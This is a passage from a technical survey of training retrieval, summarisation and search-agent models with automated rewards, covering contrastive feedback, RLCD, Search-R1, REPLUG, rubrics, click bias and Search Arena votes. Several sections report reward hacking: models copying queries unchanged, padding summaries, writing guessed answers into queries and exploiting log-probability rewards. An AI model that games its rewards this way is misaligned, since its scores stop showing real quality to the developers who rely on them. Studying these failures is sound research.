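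| Documents | BM25 alone | Queries without alignment | RLAIF | RLCD | Contrastive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter (4 collections) | 0.246 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.290 | 0.302 |
| Longer (3 collections) | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 0.494 | 0.497 |

For the shorter documents, adding ordinary queries raised nDCG@10 by 0.046, and contrastive feedback added another 0.010. Contrastive feedback helped most on the three collections with the highest average similarity between documents, adding 0.019 on TREC-COVID, 0.017 on ArguAna and 0.009 on Touché. On the other four, the change ranged from −0.005 to +0.006. Seven collections is a small sample, but this pattern would be expected if distinctiveness improves the results.

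For summaries, Dong and colleagues introduced Rouge-diff, which takes the words that occur in one document but in none of its neighbours and measures the share of them that the summary includes. On Gigaword, an English news collection, the original FLAN-T5 scored 11.9 and GPT-4 scored 17.6. RLAIF raised FLAN-T5's score to 18.5 and RLCD raised it to 19.3. Contrastive feedback raised it more than either.

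RLAIF and RLCD both raised the Rouge-diff score by more than half, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that such pointwise methods are "inherently incapable of capturing distinctiveness". The models may have learned to include more detail without seeing the neighbouring documents, and some of that detail would be distinctive. Or the summaries may just have got longer. Rouge-diff has no penalty for length, so a summary that copied the whole document would get a perfect score.

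The human evaluation guards against this, because the three students who compared summaries for the 200 groups also had to consider concision. They didn't know which model had written which set, and they preferred the trained models' summaries to the original models' in both languages. The trained models have only 3 and 7 billion parameters but did about as well as GPT-4, which was slightly ahead in Chinese.

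However, with only one verdict per group, a set of summaries could have won by being much more distinctive, even with a few more errors. The evaluation also left out RLAIF and RLCD, so it gives no evidence that people prefer contrastive feedback to either method.

### Gaps in the case for contrastive feedback

The study has no RLHF baseline, so it doesn't measure how good a summariser trained on human feedback would be. A round of 1,000 groups of four costs about $5,700, so a small comparison was probably affordable.

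The RLAIF baseline was weak too. Dong and colleagues partly blame its results in Chinese on BELLE's limited ability, which made the feedback unreliable. A current model that read the whole group before judging might do much better. The study therefore shows that contrastive feedback beats feedback from weak 2023 judges, but not how it compares with feedback from people or a strong judge.

Using the same encoder to form the groups and compute the rewards creates another problem. If Contriever gives two similar stories very different vectors, they will rarely end up in the same group. If a difference between two stories barely changes their vectors, the reward for mentioning it will be small or random.

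*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found that Contriever and other dense retrievers favoured short documents, information near the beginning, repeated names and literal matches. When several of these biases combined, the retrievers chose a document containing the answer to a query over one without it less than 10% of the time. These tests used queries, not summaries, but a summariser trained on rewards from such a retriever could learn to repeat names and copy opening sentences.

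*SAGE* (2025), a study of query rewriting, reports that models trained with retrieval scores as the reward quickly learned to return the original query unchanged, which already scored well. The researchers had to add a penalty for copying.

A distinctive summary can also be false. "Philippine stocks rise after New York losses" would probably still be closest to the first story and so earn the full reward of 10. The same problem has appeared in image captioning, where rewards for distinctiveness have a longer history. *Show, Tell and Discriminate* (2018) rewarded captions for matching their own image better than other images, which made them less generic. But *No Detail Left Behind* (Gaur, Singh and Tapaswi, 2024) found that training on this kind of reward tends to make captions less faithful and can make models invent details.

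Other summaries would be true but useless. If two versions of a news story differ only in the time of the last update, a summary that gives the update time can score higher than one that explains what happened.

The drift penalty helps with some of these problems by discouraging garbled text and any claim that the original model would have been very unlikely to write. But it compares the output with what the original model tends to write, not with the document, so it does little about errors that the original model already tended to make. Its strength also depends on β. In a group of four, moving from last place to first raises the reward by 7.5. With β at 1, the penalty would cancel this gain only once the output had become about 1,800 times as probable as it was under the original model.

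A developer could add a second reward, for content. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes one that also needs no human labels. A language model lists the topics in a summary, and the summary earns a reward for covering the topics of its source documents. Computing this reward takes up to two seconds per example, so 31,000 summaries would take up to about 17 hours. The reward would discourage a summary that consisted of a timestamp, but a summary can cover the right topics and still get the facts wrong.

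### Later rewards based on rank

Several later methods also reward rank, and their results help explain why Dong and colleagues' choice was sensible. *GRAPE* (2025) describes training a model to rewrite queries for image search. When the reward was the similarity between the query and the target image, the model could raise the reward by adding words like "real-world" or "environment", which made the query more similar to the target but also to many other images. With a rank reward, adding such words helps only if it moves the target above competing images.

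A reward based on the target's rank also gives the model more to learn from than a reward for hit or miss. *R2QRec* (2026), a study of queries for recommendation, tested both on books. When the model was rewarded only for getting the target into the top results, about 88% of training steps taught it nothing, because all the outputs being compared earned the same reward. With a reward based on the logarithm of the target's rank, the share fell to 6.4%.

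The closest recent successor is DocOpt, which Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning*. DocOpt trains a model to rewrite documents so that a particular retriever finds them more easily. The reward is the change in nDCG@5 when a rewritten document replaces the original and all other documents stay the same. This change is averaged separately over queries the document should answer and queries it should not.

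Uzan and colleagues compared rank and similarity rewards on three code-search collections. On a scale of 0 to 100, average nDCG@5 was 75.1 with an untrained rewriter, 76.4 with the similarity reward and 77.3 with the rank reward. The rank reward did better than the similarity reward, but by less than one point.

The transfer test is more worrying for any method that relies on one encoder. One rewriter was trained with a Qwen retriever and another with an OpenAI retriever, and each was then tested with both retrievers on a collection of visual documents.

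| Rewriter | nDCG@5 with Qwen's retriever | nDCG@5 with OpenAI's retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.5 | 53.3 |
| Trained with Qwen's retriever | 57.4 | 52.2 |
| Trained with OpenAI's retriever | 51.5 | 57.7 |

Each rewriter gained four to five points with the retriever used to train it and lost about one point with the other, so some of what the models learned was specific to one retriever. Dong and colleagues' method seems to have transferred better, since it used Contriever for the rewards but improved retrieval with both BM25 and a separately trained dense retriever. Still, a better rank in the encoder that supplies the reward is poor evidence that people will find a text more distinctive.

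DocOpt also needs labelled queries, and replacing them with synthetic ones removed most of the benefit. With Qwen's retriever, labelled queries raised the average score by 4.8 points and synthetic queries by 0.3. With OpenAI's, the gains were 4.3 and 0.9 points. Training used few labels, at least for code search, where one run used 407 queries and cost about $2 in computing. Even at $5 per query, having people label that many would cost about $2,000.

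### Preferences from opposite instructions

RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) has a similar name to contrastive feedback but compares different things. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) developed it to improve on RLAIF, in which a judge often has to choose between two outputs of almost equal quality. They have the model answer each prompt twice, once with an instruction to be, for example, harmless, and once with an instruction to be harmful. They label the first answer as better without checking, then train a reward model and continue as in RLHF.

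RLCD worked well with a weak model. When LLaMA-7B supplied the preferences, people comparing 200 pairs of outputs rated RLCD 5.62 for harmlessness on average and RLAIF 3.38, on a scale where 4.5 is a tie. When the larger LLaMA-30B supplied them, the averages were 4.71 and 4.29. Yang and colleagues also measured how often the reward models agreed with 2,000 human preferences.

| Model supplying the preferences | Harmlessness, RLAIF | Harmlessness, RLCD | Helpfulness, RLAIF | Helpfulness, RLCD |
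|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.6% | 52.4% | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| LLaMA-30B | 45.7% | 55.9% | 66.2% | 66.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so on harmlessness RLAIF did worse than chance and RLCD only slightly better. On helpfulness, the larger model almost closed the gap. RLCD seems to have an advantage because a weak model can write a good and a bad answer on request more reliably than it can judge which of two answers is better. Current models are much better judges, so they probably gain less from RLCD.

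The labels can also be wrong. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) notes that the answer to the positive prompt isn't always better, because a model may misunderstand the instruction and generation is partly random. Its method also has the model score both answers.

To apply RLCD to search, a developer could ask a model for one specific summary and one vague summary of each document. The model would still read only that document, so it could fill the specific summary with details that all the neighbouring documents share. This may be why RLCD did not help in Dong and colleagues' retrieval test, where a retriever trained on the RLCD model's queries performed slightly worse than one trained on the original model's queries.

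### The likelihood of a query

Another signal that needs no human judgment is query likelihood, the probability that a language model would write a given query after reading a document. If the query consists of the tokens $q_1, \dots, q_n$, the likelihood is

$$p(q \mid d) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(q_t \mid q_1, \dots, q_{t-1}, d)$$

A model that generates synthetic queries already computes these probabilities, so using them as feedback takes almost no extra computation. *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems* (2020) describes using the likelihood as a filter. The model generates several question-answer pairs for each passage, and the developer keeps the most probable ones. This avoids running a second model over the data, though the paper reports that the score is noisy.

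Raw likelihood is a bad guide to distinctiveness, because generic questions are easy to predict. Suppose a model gives "What is the main idea of this document?" a probability of 0.01 for each of four stories. It gives "Why did New York losses hit Philippine stocks?" a probability of 0.0001 for the first story and 0.000001 for each of the others. Raw likelihood favours the generic question by a factor of 100. A better signal divides the likelihood under the query's own document by the sum over the whole group:

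$$\frac{p(q \mid d_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{|G|} p(q \mid d_j)}$$

The generic question now scores 0.25, no better than chance, and the specific one scores 0.97. This score gives much the same information as the contrastive reward but uses a language model instead of the encoder. The language model would probably capture finer differences in meaning, but it would have to score every query against every document, which removes most of the speed advantage.

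Probabilities can also distort training when used as the reward. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model to summarise what a company knows about its users. Of the rewards it compares, those based on log-probabilities were especially easy for the model to exploit. The summaries focused on the activities that made a prediction most certain and left out most other information.

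Query likelihood can also help train the retriever itself. Before ordinary retriever training, *Unleashing the Power of LLMs in Dense Retrieval with Query Likelihood Modeling* (2025) trains a model to generate the query from a single vector that represents the passage, which encourages the vector to capture the useful information. This version still relies on human labels, however, because the queries come from MS MARCO.

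### Round-trip checks

A round-trip check tests whether a synthetic query leads back to the document it came from. The idea comes from question answering. *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (2019) describes generating a question from a passage and an answer, having a second model answer it, and keeping the question only if the two answers match. Models trained on the filtered data did better. But when the researchers inspected a small sample by hand, only 39% of the 46 examples that passed were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that failed.

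*Promptagator* (2022) adapted the check to retrieval. The developer trains a first retriever on all the synthetic pairs, searches the corpus with each query, and keeps the query only if its source passage appears among the top K results. Although the first retriever learned from the same noisy data it filters, the filter significantly improved the final retriever. The filter works because most pairs are good enough to outweigh the errors in individual pairs, but it would not help with an error that runs through the whole dataset.

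K determines how specific a query must be to pass the check. "Why did Philippine stocks fall?" would pass with K at 100, because the source story would almost certainly be in the top 100 along with similar stories. With K at 1, the check is close to the contrastive reward with the whole corpus as the group. It would then reject many reasonable queries, since people often ask questions that several documents answer.

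Developers who add generated queries to documents can use a relevance model as a simpler filter. These queries sometimes contain details that are not in the document, so *Doc2Query--* (2023) scores each query against its source and keeps only the highest-scoring ones, for example the top 30%.

All these filters waste the computation used to generate rejected queries. *Aligning Web Query Generation with Ranking Objectives via Direct Preference Optimization* (Coelho, Martins and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the query generator to produce fewer bad queries. The generator wrote five queries for each of 100,000 web pages, and a reranker scored them. The researchers then paired higher-scoring queries with lower-scoring ones and trained the generator on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. This took about ten hours on eight GPUs.

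After this training, the share of 250,000 queries that passed a round-trip check with K at 100 rose from 62% to 92%. The mean reciprocal rank of retrievers trained on the surviving queries rose from 0.164 to 0.263, measured over the top 100 results for MS MARCO documents. Some of this gain probably comes from the increase in surviving pairs from 156,000 to 231,000.

The new queries were not always more distinctive. For one page about a pickup truck, the query before training was "What makes the 2019 Ram 1500's frame and hybrid system superior?" After training, it was "2019 Ram 1500 redesign and features", which fits many more pages but also looks more like something a person would type into a search engine. A retriever has to handle real queries, so making synthetic ones as specific as possible may not be the right goal.

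With a million pairs, the retriever reached an nDCG@10 of 0.329 on MS MARCO passages, against 0.228 for BM25. Dong and colleagues' best comparable score in the BEIR experiment was 0.144. The two projects used different query writers, retrievers and amounts of data, so the difference can't be credited to the feedback. The reranker also relies on human effort, because such models usually learn from human relevance labels. A variant in which GPT-3.5 picked the best and worst query for each page scored slightly higher, at 0.334.

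### Whether current models still need this training

FLAN-T5, which wrote the identical summaries that motivated Dong and colleagues, is far weaker than today's models. Recent evidence on whether the problem persists is indirect. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Crowd workers preferred the human summary 66 to 90% of the time, depending on the model. They rated the human summaries as more informative and faithful, though GPT-5.4 and Claude wrote more coherently.

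Liu and colleagues also found that the models used a less varied vocabulary than people and wrote in similar styles. But they measured variety within each summary, so a model could score poorly and still write clearly different summaries of two similar stories. *LLM or Human?* (2026) compared research abstracts with one another and instead found more varied wording where a language model had been involved. It suggests that researchers' own abstracts follow strong conventions.

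Lost detail in summaries may matter more than style. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examined 4,300 model-written summaries and found that the odds of an overly general conclusion were about twice as high as in the original abstracts. If one trial tested a drug on children and another on adults over 65, summarizing both trials as "the drug is effective" omits the detail a searcher needs to choose between them.

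In DocOpt's retrieval experiments, a capable general model did not automatically write text that set a document apart for a retriever, and training a small model still helped. Rewrites by one baseline, GPT-5.4 mini without special training, raised the average nDCG@5 of OpenAI's smaller retriever from 58.4 to 60.8 but slightly lowered that of the larger one, from 66.2 to 65.8. A trained rewriter with at most 4 billion parameters reached 67.9 with the smaller retriever and 70.6 with the larger one.

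None of these studies had people compare a current model's summaries of near-identical documents. A better model would probably include more specific details, but if it reads one document at a time, it has no information about which details the similar documents share. Including those documents in the prompt would provide that information. The query writer that Coelho and colleagues started from already does this on a small scale, since it is given one contrasting document and told to write a query that fits the target document better. A search engine could put all ten results into one prompt, but that would add cost and delay to every search, whereas a model trained with contrastive feedback can write its summaries in advance.

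## Rewarding search outcomes and learning from users

Rewards computed from the documents can measure whether a summary or query fits its own document, but not whether a search succeeded. A developer who knows the right result in advance can check this directly by having the language model run the search and basing its reward on whether it gave the correct answer or found documents that people had already marked as relevant.

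### Rewarding correct answers

A search agent is a language model that decides what to search for, reads the results and searches again if necessary before it answers. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained one with a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, without anyone judging the searches themselves.

One example question asks for the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The agent searched for the perfume, found that the singer was Britney Spears, searched for her birthplace, and then looked up McComb. Its answer, "McComb, Mississippi", matched the reference. A model trained on the same questions without a search engine guessed Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

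The training questions came from NQ and HotpotQA, and the agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with a dense retriever that returned three passages per search. It could take four actions per question, which allowed three searches and an answer. Jin and colleagues trained it with PPO for 500 steps of 512 attempts each. The retrieved passages appear in the same text as the agent's words, so they excluded the passages from the training loss. When the passages were included, the main model's average score fell from 0.431 to 0.343.

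The table shows the share of exactly correct answers for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The first method searches once, using the question as the query, and involves no training. The second is trained with reinforcement learning on the same questions but never searches.

| Test set | One search, untrained | Trained without search | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (used in training) | 0.349 | 0.297 | 0.480 |
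| HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.299 | 0.242 | 0.433 |
| TriviaQA | 0.585 | 0.539 | 0.638 |
| PopQA | 0.392 | 0.202 | 0.457 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.235 | 0.273 | 0.382 |
| MuSiQue | 0.058 | 0.083 | 0.196 |
| Bamboogle | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.432 |
| Average | 0.304 | 0.276 | 0.431 |

The agent improved on all seven question sets, including five that contributed no training questions. Larger models gained more. The average score rose from 0.270 with one search to 0.325 with Search-R1 for the 3-billion-parameter model, and from 0.281 to 0.479 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

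*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, still uses Search-R1 as its baseline, but its reward gives partial credit by including the F1 score. F1 combines the share of the agent's words that are in the reference with the share of the reference's words that the agent gave. "McComb" alone would get 0 for exact match but an F1 of 0.67. *LexiHorizon* (2026) instead uses a model judge to compare meanings and give a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so a correct answer in different words can score 1.

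### How many judgments one answer replaces

With this kind of reward, people write questions and reference answers instead of judging search results. Each reference answer can be used to score any number of searches and stays valid when the model changes, so the developer avoids the repeated data collection that on-policy preferences require.

In a variant of Search-R1, the agent attempts each question five times, with up to three searches per attempt and three passages per search. One reference answer therefore replaces up to 45 passage judgments each time the question is used. At the crowd price of 36 cents each, 45 judgments would cost $16.20.

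The main run consisted of 256,000 attempts. If each attempt included only one search, people would have had to judge 768,000 passages, at a cost of about $276,000. With three searches per attempt, the cost would be about $829,000. The true saving is smaller than these figures, because many passages would come up repeatedly and people could reuse their labels.

Zhang and colleagues make a similar comparison for MS MARCO. They assume that every human annotation costs 9 cents, so judging 31 passages for each of 491,007 queries would cost $1.37 million, while writing one answer per query would cost about $44,000. Writing an answer surely takes longer than judging a passage, since the writer has to find the answer first. But each answer would have to cost $2.79, 31 times as much as a judgment, to eliminate the saving.

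Questions that need several searches are harder to write, but a developer may not need very many. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, trained their agents on 9,000 questions. If each question and its answer took ten minutes to write, at $15 an hour, that many would cost $22,500.

Some answers also become outdated. In NQ, the answer to "who is currently the longest serving supreme court justice" is Anthony Kennedy, who retired in 2018. An agent that searched today's web and answered correctly would get no reward, so questions about current facts need regular checking.

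### Finding documents already known to be relevant

The reward can also depend on the documents found, if people have already identified the relevant ones for some other purpose. *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) took its labels from systematic reviews, which try to collect all the research on a medical question. It treated the studies each review cited as the relevant documents. A model with 3 billion parameters rewrote the review's question as a search query, sent it to a real search engine, and received a reward based on the share of those studies that the search returned. A smaller reward encouraged the correct output format.

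The training set had 12,801 questions for PubMed, a database of medical papers, and 5,074 for ClinicalTrials.gov. After training, the model's PubMed queries found 65% of the known papers in the top 3,000 results, compared with 10% for the original queries. An earlier model, which had learned to imitate example queries prepared by people and GPT-4o, found 25%. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the trained model scored 63%, compared with 18% for the original queries and 32% for the earlier model.

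This is a large improvement, and nobody had to write an example query. But the reward suits people willing to screen thousands of results, such as systematic reviewers. It doesn't penalise a query for returning 2,990 irrelevant papers alongside the relevant ones. It also gives no credit for finding a relevant paper that the reviewers missed.

The method still needs a reasonable number of labelled queries. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with only 818 training queries, it raised BM25's nDCG@10 from 0.573 to 0.646, but several larger models reached 0.65 to 0.69 without training. Jiang and colleagues suggest a few thousand examples work better.

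### Right answers from memory

A correct answer doesn't prove that the search worked, because the model may have known the answer already. Jiang and colleagues found this problem when they rewarded a model if its rewritten query retrieved a passage containing the answer. The model wrote its own guess into the query in 42% of cases on TriviaQA, 22% on NQ and 5% on SQuAD. On TriviaQA, most of the improvement came from these guesses. They help when they are right, but a wrong guess directs the search towards pages about the wrong answer.

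Zhao and colleagues found that the Wikipedia copy used for Search-R1 and many later search agents lacks some of the pages needed for multi-step questions. Of the 9,000 training questions, 3,321 had evidence that the agent could not retrieve, but it still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once.

Whether such answers affect training depends on the algorithm. Zhao and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question. If attempt i earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

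$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of five attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.2 and each wrong one about −0.8. If all five are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Every attempt was correct for 831 of the questions without evidence, so these did no harm. On the other 866, almost 10% of the training set, training favored some attempts over others when the difference was probably a lucky guess.

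Adding the missing pages raised the scores by two to six percentage points, more than switching between the four training methods did. Developers with a private corpus should therefore check that the corpus contains the evidence for each question before paying for more questions or trying a more sophisticated reward.

An outcome reward also gives every search in an attempt the same credit. In the perfume example, the agent already had the answer after two searches, but the third earned as much as the others. Several 2026 methods also reward how the model searched, not only its final answer:

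- *OASES* (2026) has the model try to answer after each search and rewards the search for how much the answer improves.
- *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards search results for containing the information in the reference answer.
- *Search-G1* (2026) still gives one reward for the whole attempt, but the reward depends on more than a correct answer. It also depends on whether the model could have answered without searching and whether it relied on what it found. Both are estimates from the model's internal state, which can become outdated as the model changes, so they need updating during training.

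None of these needs relevance judgments, but scoring individual steps is not always better than rewarding only the outcome. The first search for the perfume might receive no step-by-step reward, because knowing the singer's name doesn't yet answer the question. Zhao and colleagues compared the outcome reward with three methods that score steps, across five settings with different models and prompt formats. The outcome reward had the best average in three of them. One step-scoring method, which rewards each search for raising the probability of the correct answer, nearly matched it on the strongest model (49.1% against 49.5%) but scored far lower on a weaker one (29.7% against 45.5%).

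The same study suggests that outcome rewards don't necessarily teach a model to write better queries. Given the same search history, the untrained model's next query found 41.7% of the supporting documents on average, while the trained agent's found 37.2%, though the trained agent retrieved fewer documents it had already seen. DeepRetrieval's reward may work better for a developer who wants a good query writer for an ordinary search engine.

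### Scoring documents by the likelihood of the answer

A reference answer can also produce labels for training a retriever. The idea is that a useful document makes the correct answer more probable. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, retrieve 20 documents for an input, give them to a language model one at a time, and record the probability $p_i$ of the correct output with document i. They turn these probabilities into target shares $t_i$ that add up to 1:

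$$t_i = \frac{\exp(p_i/\beta)}{\sum_j \exp(p_j/\beta)}$$

The sum covers the 20 retrieved documents. With β set to 0.1, as in the paper, small differences in probability become large differences in the shares. The retriever's own similarity scores go through the same kind of formula, with a constant γ in place of β, to give its shares $s_i$. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the two sets:

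$$L = \sum_i s_i \log \frac{s_i}{t_i}$$

The loss is zero when the retriever's shares match the targets. Training changes only the retriever, so the language model can be commercial as long as its provider reveals the probabilities.

The original version doesn't need people to write answers. Shi and colleagues cut 800,000 stretches of text in half and used the first half of each as the input and the second as the correct output. For question answering, however, the correct output is a reference answer that somebody has to write, as in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

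Shi and colleagues measured how well eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models predicted text. Adding documents from an ordinary retriever improved their predictions by 4.7% on average, and training the retriever raised the improvement to 7.7%. Training the retriever helped much less on a set of multiple-choice exams, where it raised the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model, from 71.4% to 71.8%.

A retriever trained this way may transfer badly because its labels depend on what the language model has already learned. Suppose the question is where Britney Spears was born, and the retriever returns her biography and an unrelated page. The table shows invented probabilities for two models.

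| Document | Probability of the answer, model that doesn't know it | Target share | Probability of the answer, model that knows it | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 0.90 | over 99.9% | 0.95 | 62% |
| Unrelated page | 0.10 | under 0.1% | 0.90 | 38% |

The biography is equally relevant in both cases, but the second model's labels give the unrelated page more than half the biography's score. A retriever trained on many such labels learns to fill the gaps in one model's knowledge, which differ from those in another model's.

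*LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that each model answered best with passages chosen as useful for it, less well with passages people had marked as relevant, and worst with passages chosen for a different model.

The labels also depend on the task and on the exact wording of the reference answer. Zhang and colleagues note that a retriever trained on such labels may not even suit a different measure of success on the same task. Their retriever, trained on MS MARCO answers, did worse than BM25 on average across 14 other collections.

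Transfer sometimes succeeds. Shi and colleagues trained their retriever on probabilities from a single GPT-3 model, and it helped all eight language models. In *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026), a query rewriter trained on a language model's usefulness scores for documents that BM25 had found also worked well with a dense retriever. Those scores don't require a reference answer. Testing a new combination of retriever and model costs little compared with labelling, so developers have little reason to assume that transfer will succeed or fail.

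### Rubrics for long answers

Exact-match rewards work only for questions with a short, definite answer. In the Search Arena project, users of search-equipped chatbots asked for a simple fact in only 19% of their prompts. In most of the rest, they asked for analysis, recommendations or explanations, for which two good answers can differ completely.

For these questions, developers can write a rubric, a list of things that a good answer to one particular question should do. A model judge checks each item, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer satisfies:

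$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of item k, and $z_k$ is 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. In an invented rubric for "How does a weak peso affect Philippine companies?", an answer earns three points for explaining that exporters gain, three for explaining that companies with dollar debts lose, two for giving recent figures and two for citing a source for each figure. An answer that does everything except cite its sources scores 0.8.

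Writing a rubric requires someone who knows what a good answer contains. In the clinical study described earlier, clinicians wrote the rubrics, which took 17.7 minutes and cost $29.50 each. At that price, rubrics for 1,000 research questions would cost $29,500. Checking long reports is much cheaper, at 27 cents each for the model judge in *DRBench Pro*. If the model in training wrote five reports per question, grading one pass over the 1,000 questions would cost $1,350, and it would take about 22 passes for grading to cost as much as the rubrics.

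Rubrics can also take less human time than direct preference comparisons. WebGPT's labellers needed about ten minutes per pair of answers, so comparing all ten pairs among five answers would take about 100 minutes. A rubric that takes 18 minutes to write can be used to score the same five answers and every later version.

A model can draft a rubric for about 2 cents, and an expert could edit the draft instead of starting from nothing. But the draft might omit something only an expert would know to ask for. Answers would then get full marks without it, and training would never reward the model for including it.

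Even a good rubric becomes less useful as the model improves, because answers that satisfy every item all earn the same reward. Developers can add new items during training, as in *Dr Tulu* (2025), a system cited by Zhao and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning with "evolving rubrics". If experts write the new items, developers again bear some of the recurring cost of on-policy feedback.

### Clicks and position bias

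Search engines also get free feedback from their users' clicks. When a user skips the first result and opens the fourth, that suggests they prefer the fourth. The user knows what they were looking for, while a hired labeller has to guess. A popular search engine also collects more clicks in a day than the number of judgments it could buy in a year.

But people click more on results near the top, partly because they never look at the rest. This is called position bias. A simple model separates the two causes of a click:

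$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{user looks at position } k) \times P(\text{user wants the result})$$

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for the bias by dividing the clicks by the first probability. In the invented example below, each result appears 1,000 times.

| | Result A, position 1 | Result B, position 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 300 | 100 |
| Share of users who look at the position | 100% | 25% |
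| Corrected clicks | 300 | 400 |

A seems three times as good as B before the correction, but B seems better afterwards, because 40% of the people who saw it clicked on it. A search engine can estimate how many users look at each position by randomly swapping results for a small part of its traffic. If the same result gets a quarter as many clicks in position 4 as in position 1, the estimated share of users who look at position 4 is 25%.

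The correction also magnifies random error. B's 100 clicks have a standard error of about 9, which becomes 38 after the division, so its lead of 100 corrected clicks is only about 2.5 standard errors. An error in the estimated share of users who look at position 4 matters even more. If the share were actually 35%, B would have only 286 corrected clicks and A would be ahead. No correction can help a document that the search engine never shows, and pooling leaves the same gap in human judgments.

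Clicks are especially direct feedback for a model that writes result summaries, because users choose a result after reading its summary. But a summary that overstates what the page contains will also attract clicks. Developers can ignore clicks when the user leaves the page quickly, though a user who finds a fact in five seconds would then count as dissatisfied.

### When users click nothing

Generated answers remove much of this feedback. Someone who asks where Britney Spears was born can read "McComb, Mississippi" at the top of the page and leave without clicking. A user who finds the answer useless may do the same, so the log looks identical in both cases. It also doesn't show which of the retrieved pages supported the answer.

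Other behaviour provides weaker evidence. A user who immediately rephrases the question was probably dissatisfied, but a follow-up question can also mean the first answer was interesting. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are clearer, but the people who press them may not be typical users, and a single rating doesn't show whether the facts, the sources or the length caused it.

The largest companies can collect many ratings even if very few users give them. If one in 10,000 of AI Overviews' 2.5 billion monthly users rated a single answer each month, Google would receive 250,000 ratings a month. Buying that many at the crowd price would cost $90,000. At the same rate, a university library with 10,000 users would receive one rating a month.

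### Votes in Search Arena

A public website can collect more informative feedback by showing two answers side by side. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this for language models with web search. Users asked any question, received answers from two anonymous models, and could vote for the one they preferred. In seven weeks, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, from 11,650 users in 136 countries.

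At WebGPT's estimated $5 per comparison, that many votes would have cost about $63,000. The researchers did not pay voters, but the site still had to run two models and their searches for every question. The votes are also less useful to a developer who wants to train a different model, because they compare other models' outputs.

The votes were not random. Three experts reviewed 100 of them and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some disagreement is natural because only the user knew why they had asked.

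To find out what users liked, Miroyan and colleagues added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model. A positive coefficient for a feature means that answers with more of it tended to win. The last column of the table converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer beats an otherwise equal one if it has one more unit of the feature on the study's normalised scale.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
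|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| More citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| More citations that support their claims | 0.285 | 57% |
| More citations that are irrelevant to their claims | 0.273 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Many users seem to have treated the presence of citations as a sign of quality without opening them. Users also tended to prefer answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and were slightly less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that some Wikipedia articles were too broad for the question or too old to cover recent news.

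These are correlations, so they don't prove that adding an irrelevant citation would win votes. Answers with many citations may have been better in other ways the analysis didn't measure. The results for supporting and irrelevant citations come from only about 800 conversations, and a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim. Reasoning models generally won more often than comparable models despite citing fewer sources, so citations were not decisive.

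Still, a reward model trained on these votes would probably learn to favour long answers with many citations, whether or not the sources support the claims. The developer could include length and number of citations as inputs when fitting the reward model, then leave them out when computing rewards. That would remove the incentive to add useless citations, but also the credit for a longer answer that is better because it explains more. Checking whether each source supports its claim addresses the problem more directly, but the developer would have to pay for people or a model to read the sources that the voters didn't open.

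## Checking automated feedback against people

Model grades, similarity scores, clicks and votes are all proxies for a searcher's own judgment of the results, and any of them can be consistently wrong. For example, Search Arena's users tended to vote for answers with more citations even when the citations were irrelevant. To find such errors, a developer has to compare these signals with careful human judgments that were not used to build the system.

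### Why the test labels must stay out of training

A retriever trained on an automated judge's labels learns the judge's consistent errors, such as a preference for passages that repeat the query. The judge will then score the retriever higher whether or not its results have improved, so the score can't show whether the training worked.

Human labels also become a less reliable test once a developer has used them to make choices. Suppose a developer tries 42 prompts on 300 human labels, and every prompt really agrees with people 80% of the time. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best one would appear to agree about 85% of the time by luck. On new labels, it would agree 80% of the time. The developer therefore needs one set of labels for training and choosing prompts, and another for the final check.

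### Drawing and labelling the sample

A basic audit has five steps:

1. Divide the judge's labels into groups (strata) by type of query, language, the system that found the document, and the grade the judge gave.
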